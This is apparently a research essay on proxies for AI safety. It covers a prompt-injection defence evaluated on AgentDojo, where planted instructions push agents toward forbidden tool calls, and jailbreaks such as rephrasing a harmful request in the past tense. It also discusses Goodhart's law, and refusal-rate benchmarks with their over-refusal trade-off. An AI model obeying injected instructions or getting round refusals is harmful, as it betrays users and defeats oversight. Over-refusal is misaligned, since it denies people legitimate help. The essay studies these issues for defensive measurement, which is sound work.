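Chen and colleagues then trained on text attacks, and their results are the best evidence here that a realistic threat can also be measurable. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent makes a forbidden tool call, such as sending information to the attacker. A program can check this without anyone having to judge what counts as harmful.

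Chen and colleagues generated the attacks while training a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model made up to 240 attempts to write each injection, and a judge scored how well each attempt worked against the model in training. The researchers saved the best injections and reused them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones. Both models had to learn what they should have done when they met an injection. Chen and colleagues took the right answer from the undefended model, by showing it the same task with the injection removed:

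$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to each possible answer. Norm-ball training had done much the same when it copied the original picture's label to every altered version. Here the copying doesn't depend on a small change. An injection can be as long and strange as the attacker likes, because the user's task stays the same.

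The table shows how often attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against three versions of the larger model. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Version of the model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Like image defences before it, the earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, seemed close to a solution under fixed attacks but offered almost no protection once the attacker adapted. SecPO held up much better against an adaptive attack that differed from the one used in its training, with no noticeable loss of usefulness. The average cost of a successful attack, a measure of difficulty that also matters to real attackers, rose from $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 against SecPO.

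Seven of the 80 combinations still failed, and with so small a sample the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17 percent. A stronger attack may yet succeed against SecPO, as this one did against Meta-SecAlign. The defence also depends on the software around the model correctly marking which text comes from an untrusted source, and on the attacker not having the model's weights.

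Judges can work well when the question is narrow enough. On a separate benchmark, Chen and colleagues used models to judge whether an answer had carried out one specific planted instruction, and counted a success only if three models, asked three times each, all agreed. When they checked 1,024 answers by hand, they found no errors in these judgments, while the benchmark's official rule, which searches for a particular word, had wrongly counted 67 successes. These judges were newer than the ones in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and their task was easier, since whether an answer follows a stated instruction is a much more definite question than whether it is harmful.

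Research on language models therefore supports part of the case for a tractable threat model. Removing the limits on the attacker made the threat realistic, but it left researchers unsure whether their defences against jailbreaks were improving. Prompt injection attackers are just as unconstrained, but the results are clearer because a program can recognise a successful attack. The parts of the norm-ball approach worth keeping seem to be its clear scoring and the adaptive testing that developed around it. The case for keeping the distance limit is weaker, since its use inside models has so far given uneven results.

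Researchers who study jailbreaks can adopt the adaptive attacks and report the number of attempts, but they have no equivalent of the forbidden tool call. When the measured jailbreak success rate falls, the model may have become safer, or its answers may have changed in ways the judge misreads.

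## What the case implies for measurable proxies of safety

Researchers cannot observe security or safety directly, so they have to rely on measurable proxies, such as robust accuracy in a norm ball or the success rate of jailbreaks. They disagree about how simple a proxy should be and how long a field should keep using it.

### Arguments for a simple proxy

Researchers have to be able to tell success from failure. More than thirty published defences did not work, and other groups could show this because the original papers made claims precise enough to be disproved. Schwinn and colleagues want the same precision for language models. Among other things, they suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the user enters a particular hidden input, then testing whether an attack can extract the key. Since an input that works is known to exist, an attack that fails must have missed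 it. The test involves no harmful content, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

This argument supports definite scoring more than it supports small distances. The AgentDojo benchmark for prompt injection lets the attacker write anything, yet a program can still recognise a successful attack. Definite scoring alone was not enough, since norm-ball defences kept failing for years until researchers routinely designed attacks for each one.

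A second argument is that a simple problem is informative when it is hard to solve. Researchers first need to know why it is hard, though, because the reasons may have nothing to do with the real problem. The best score on CIFAR-10 rose from about 46 percent in 2017 to 75 percent in 2024, which is slow progress on a task that sounds easy. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7 percent of the attacked images to be invalid, so part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark itself. The rules also give the attacker the model's weights and control over every pixel, which few real attackers have.

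Rando and colleagues rely most on the argument that a field unable to solve a small, formal problem has little hope of solving a larger, vaguer one. For action spaces, this is the logic behind "necessary but not sufficient". If a real attacker can make every change in the ball, a classifier's accuracy against that attacker, $R_S$, can't exceed its accuracy in the ball, $R_B$. A low $R_B$ is therefore enough to reject the classifier, but if $R_B$ is 75 percent, $R_S$ could be anywhere from 0 to 75 percent. Because such a proxy can show that a model is weak but not that it is strong, it becomes less informative as scores improve. Near-zero scores were enough to show that undefended networks weren't robust, but the record scores of 2024 leave largely open how well those models would withstand a real attacker.

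Simple problems also attract people. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who works on safety, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that more than a third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety, and that this requires problems that can gradually build a community. The norm ball was very effective at building one. A later post he co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* mentions an adversarial robustness paper with more than 10,000 citations. The most cited paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which the post rates as equally important, had just over 1,000.

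The post also gives a technical reason for studying images. Gradient attacks on images are much stronger than attacks on text, so working on images gives researchers practice against powerful optimisers. This practice is useful because attacks will get stronger as AI systems become more capable. The argument depends on the lessons carrying over, and the post acknowledges that little knowledge had yet passed between research on images and research on text.

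### Arguments against it

Critics say that researchers work on whatever the benchmark scores. Gilmer and colleagues accepted part of this argument, writing that the number of norm-ball papers showed how measurable rules help follow-up research. The best-ranked defences were eventually all versions of adversarial training. It is much harder to show that the benchmark drew researchers away from better problems, because nobody knows what they would have done otherwise, and research on spam and malware continued alongside it.

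Another complaint is that later papers leave out a proxy's limits. The norm ball began as a toy problem, but by 2018 some defence papers were calling small changes a "major security concern in real-world applications". The best-known guide to testing defences and the paper behind RobustBench both repeated the caveats, so it seems that the papers that left them out were mainly those proposing new defences, where a modest claim makes the work look less important. The habit extends beyond image research. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34 percent documented their own blind spots.

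Schwinn and colleagues list a related objection to their own proposal, that simplified problems can create a false sense of security. In their example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. People found this by working on the real problem, after automated attacks had missed it.

Finally, nobody set a date for moving on. Croce and colleagues said when they would add threat models to RobustBench but named no result that would make them drop the existing ones. Many researchers eventually moved to language models because the technology had changed, without having answered the original question. A fixed deadline would have a drawback too, since a hard problem may need a decade. A promised review is more sensible. Schwinn and colleagues promised to re-examine their arguments a year or more after publication and invited others to challenge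 them.

### Three ways a score can mislead

Criticism of the norm ball often runs together three different failures: the score may be wrong, it may be an accurate measure of the wrong property, or it may stop tracking the property once people try to improve it. If $A$ is the accuracy that a paper reports under the attacks it tried, the gap between that figure and real security splits into two parts:

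$$A - R_S = (A - R_B) + (R_B - R_S) .$$

The part $A - R_B$ comes from weak attacks. For the k-Winners-Take-All defence, it was at least 45 percentage points. Errors of this kind were common in defences until about 2020, but have since become much smaller for the models that RobustBench accepts. The record holder lost only about two points to an attack designed for it.

The gap $R_B - R_S$ comes from the ball, so better attacks inside the ball cannot reduce it. For Kaufmann and colleagues' ResNet-50 with l-infinity training, the gap was at least 38 percentage points if the attacker could also choose among their eight unseen attacks. It existed from the beginning, in 2014, and was harmless while researchers treated the ball as a toy problem, but it became a failure when they used the score as evidence of security.

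*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity, a long-established term in psychology, as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. Validity so defined depends on the claim as well as the test. The same robust accuracy score is a valid measure of how sensitive a classifier is to small changes but a poor measure of how safe it is from attackers.

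*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates construct validity from reliability, which suffers when, for example, test questions leak into the training data or annotators make mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover. AutoAttack and RobustBench made robustness scores much more reliable but did not change what those scores represented.

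Measurement specialists check validity in several ways, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the main ones. The norm ball does unevenly on them:

- **Content validity** requires a test to cover the whole of its subject, not just the part that is easy to measure. The ball covers a small part of what attackers can do.
- **Criterion validity** requires scores to agree with some outside measure. For attacks on image classifiers there is hardly any, because so few incidents are on record.
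- **Convergent evidence** comes from agreement with related tests. Robust accuracy agrees loosely with accuracy under unseen attacks.
- **Discriminant evidence** comes from disagreement with tests of other things. Here the norm ball does well.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many of the scores rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. Robust accuracy does not have this problem, because a very accurate network trained without attacks can score zero, and more computing power raises the score only when the network also trains against attacks. However, a measure can be separate from capability and still be a poor guide to security.

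### Goodhart's law

The remaining failure appears only when people try to raise the score. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended the idea to measures in general, saying that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

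How badly this goes depends on the errors in the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results for a proxy $M$ that differs from the true goal $G$ by an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi .$$

If extreme values of $G$ are more common than extreme errors, choosing whatever has the highest $M$ still works well. As extreme errors become relatively more common, this strategy becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores increasingly come from the largest errors.

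Suppose that 95 of 100 defences have true accuracies between 40 and 50 percent and are measured correctly. The other five have a true accuracy of 20 percent but score 60 because they mask their gradients. The five worst defences then take the top five places in the ranking. So few errors would do little harm in a random sample, but they do a lot when everyone copies the top-ranked defences. Research on norm balls before 2018 somewhat resembled this, and it shows how weak attacks and Goodhart's law can combine.

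Goodhart's law can also operate when every score is accurate. The best evidence is the 2019 experiment on 100 ImageNet classes. Robust accuracy was a useful proxy for robustness to unseen attacks up to a point, after which larger l-infinity training budgets raised robust accuracy but lowered that robustness. This is a single experiment with one family of training methods, though, and l2 training carried over much better to unseen attacks. It shows that the law applied to some of the research, but not that all progress on the benchmark was meaningless.

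Gilmer and colleagues saw adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law. A classifier's output measures what a picture shows, but it becomes unreliable when an attacker optimises the picture against it. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post gives this as a main reason to care about robustness. In future, one AI system might learn a measure of human values and another might act to raise its score on that measure. The second system could exploit any weaknesses in the measure instead of doing what people want. Researchers who trained networks to resist attacks in a norm ball were therefore studying a small version of the problem that affected their own benchmark.

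### Questions to ask of a proxy

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) concluded from the case that researchers should avoid "focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification", though they agreed that simplified problems help drive progress. They suggested studying attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand. They also wanted defences to use advantages that the standard rules leave out. For example, a car with several cameras could check their images against one another.

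Using several simplifications spreads the risk, but it doesn't show how much to trust any one of them. The history of the norm ball suggests four questions that a proxy's designers could answer in advance:

1. **Whose behaviour does it model?** Gilmer and colleagues looked for an attacker who had to follow the norm-ball rules and couldn't find one.
2. **What lies outside it?** A list of exclusions is most useful next to the score, where people who never read the original paper will see it.
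3. **What transfer would justify it?** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that solutions would help with other problems, but did not say how much help would count as success.
4. **What result would retire it?** Without an answer, a benchmark tends to last until people lose interest.

### A worked example: refusal rates

Many developers and researchers measure a language model's safety by its refusal rate. They send the model a list of harmful requests and calculate the share it declines. Like robust accuracy, the refusal rate takes little effort to measure, is repeatable, and is easy to compare between models.

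Safety benchmarks usually model a user who makes a harmful request once and then gives up. Of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68 percent used isolated, single-turn exchanges, and 81 percent tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. Some benchmarks include jailbreaks, but often from a fixed list. A determined user rephrases the request, splits it up or tries again, as the attackers who defeated image defences did.

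A plain refusal rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

$$\text{expected frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real queries} .$$

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and take the shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The values in the last column below come directly from the formula, because the paper's printed figures for violence and sexual content do not match it.

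| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The model failed to refuse requests for sexual content about seven times as often as requests about self-harm, but by this estimate, unrefused requests for sexual content would be about 800 times as common in use as unrefused requests about self-harm. One answer that helps someone hurt themselves may still do more harm than thousands of explicit stories, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity.

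The measure most obviously omits usefulness. Rando and colleagues note that a model can be safe but useless if it refuses every request. Suppose a model refuses any request that it rates above some level of danger. If its developers lower that level, its refusal rate might rise from 90 to 98 percent on harmful requests, but also from 5 to 25 percent on harmless ones. The refusal rate on harmful requests has improved, though the model is no better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

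This appears to happen in practice. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which use harmless requests that sound dangerous. Researchers should therefore report the two scores together.

Other exclusions are harder to fix by adding a second score. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A count of questions may miss tests in which an agent carries out a task, and those tests are better suited to measuring these abilities. Still, a model that refuses every harmful request from its users could have any of these abilities, so a refusal rate is no evidence about them.

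Desai and colleagues found that results often didn't transfer even between refusal benchmarks, which ranked models in different orders. Correlations between benchmarks of the same safety concept, including refusal, were frequently close to zero or negative. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal benchmarks that use free-form answers and a judge. Across benchmarks of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

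"Refusal" may cover several separate abilities, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. If so, a single refusal rate can't represent all of them. A stronger test would follow the one for norm balls by training a model to refuse one set of requests, then measuring how much of the gain appears on other kinds of request and under attacks designed for that model. The final step would be to compare scores with misuse in deployed systems. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm users encounter, and the same caution applies to refusals.

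Several results could justify dropping the measure. One is saturation, where the best models score hardly better than middling ones. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks for this reason. Another is that models with very different refusal rates comply equally often with a persistent attacker. A third is that gains in refusal come entirely from extra caution. Developers could set the thresholds before running the tests, which would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

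Until then, refusal rates are a reasonable basic check, for example to catch a new model version that has lost behaviour its predecessor had. A low rate is a warning sign in a capable model, although a very weak model might comply without producing anything dangerous. A high rate shows only that the model refuses most of the requests on the test list. Like robust accuracy, refusal rates are better at exposing problems than at ruling them out.

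### How far one case can go

The history of the norm ball benchmark shows that a field can improve a precise, widely accepted score for years without a matching gain in security. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people study this benchmark partly for its well-known faults, so it is not a random sample of safety measures. The case also lacks a comparison group, since no second field of image robustness started in 2014 with a different benchmark.

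Bean and colleagues' panel of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Some of that evidence was thin, such as a claim that the benchmark's design better captured what users intended. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Weak support for a proxy is therefore common, but a weakly supported benchmark may still measure the right thing, and the survey did not track what happened to each benchmark as scores rose.

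Image robustness was also unusual because few people were known to be attacking image classifiers with small changes. Researchers therefore had no steady supply of real attacks from which to learn where the benchmark was wrong, as designers of spam filters do every day. This makes the case most relevant to safety measures in the same position, such as tests for dangers that have not yet occurred, where a misleading score could go unnoticed for a long time. It gives much less reason to distrust a simple measure that people can regularly check against real failures.
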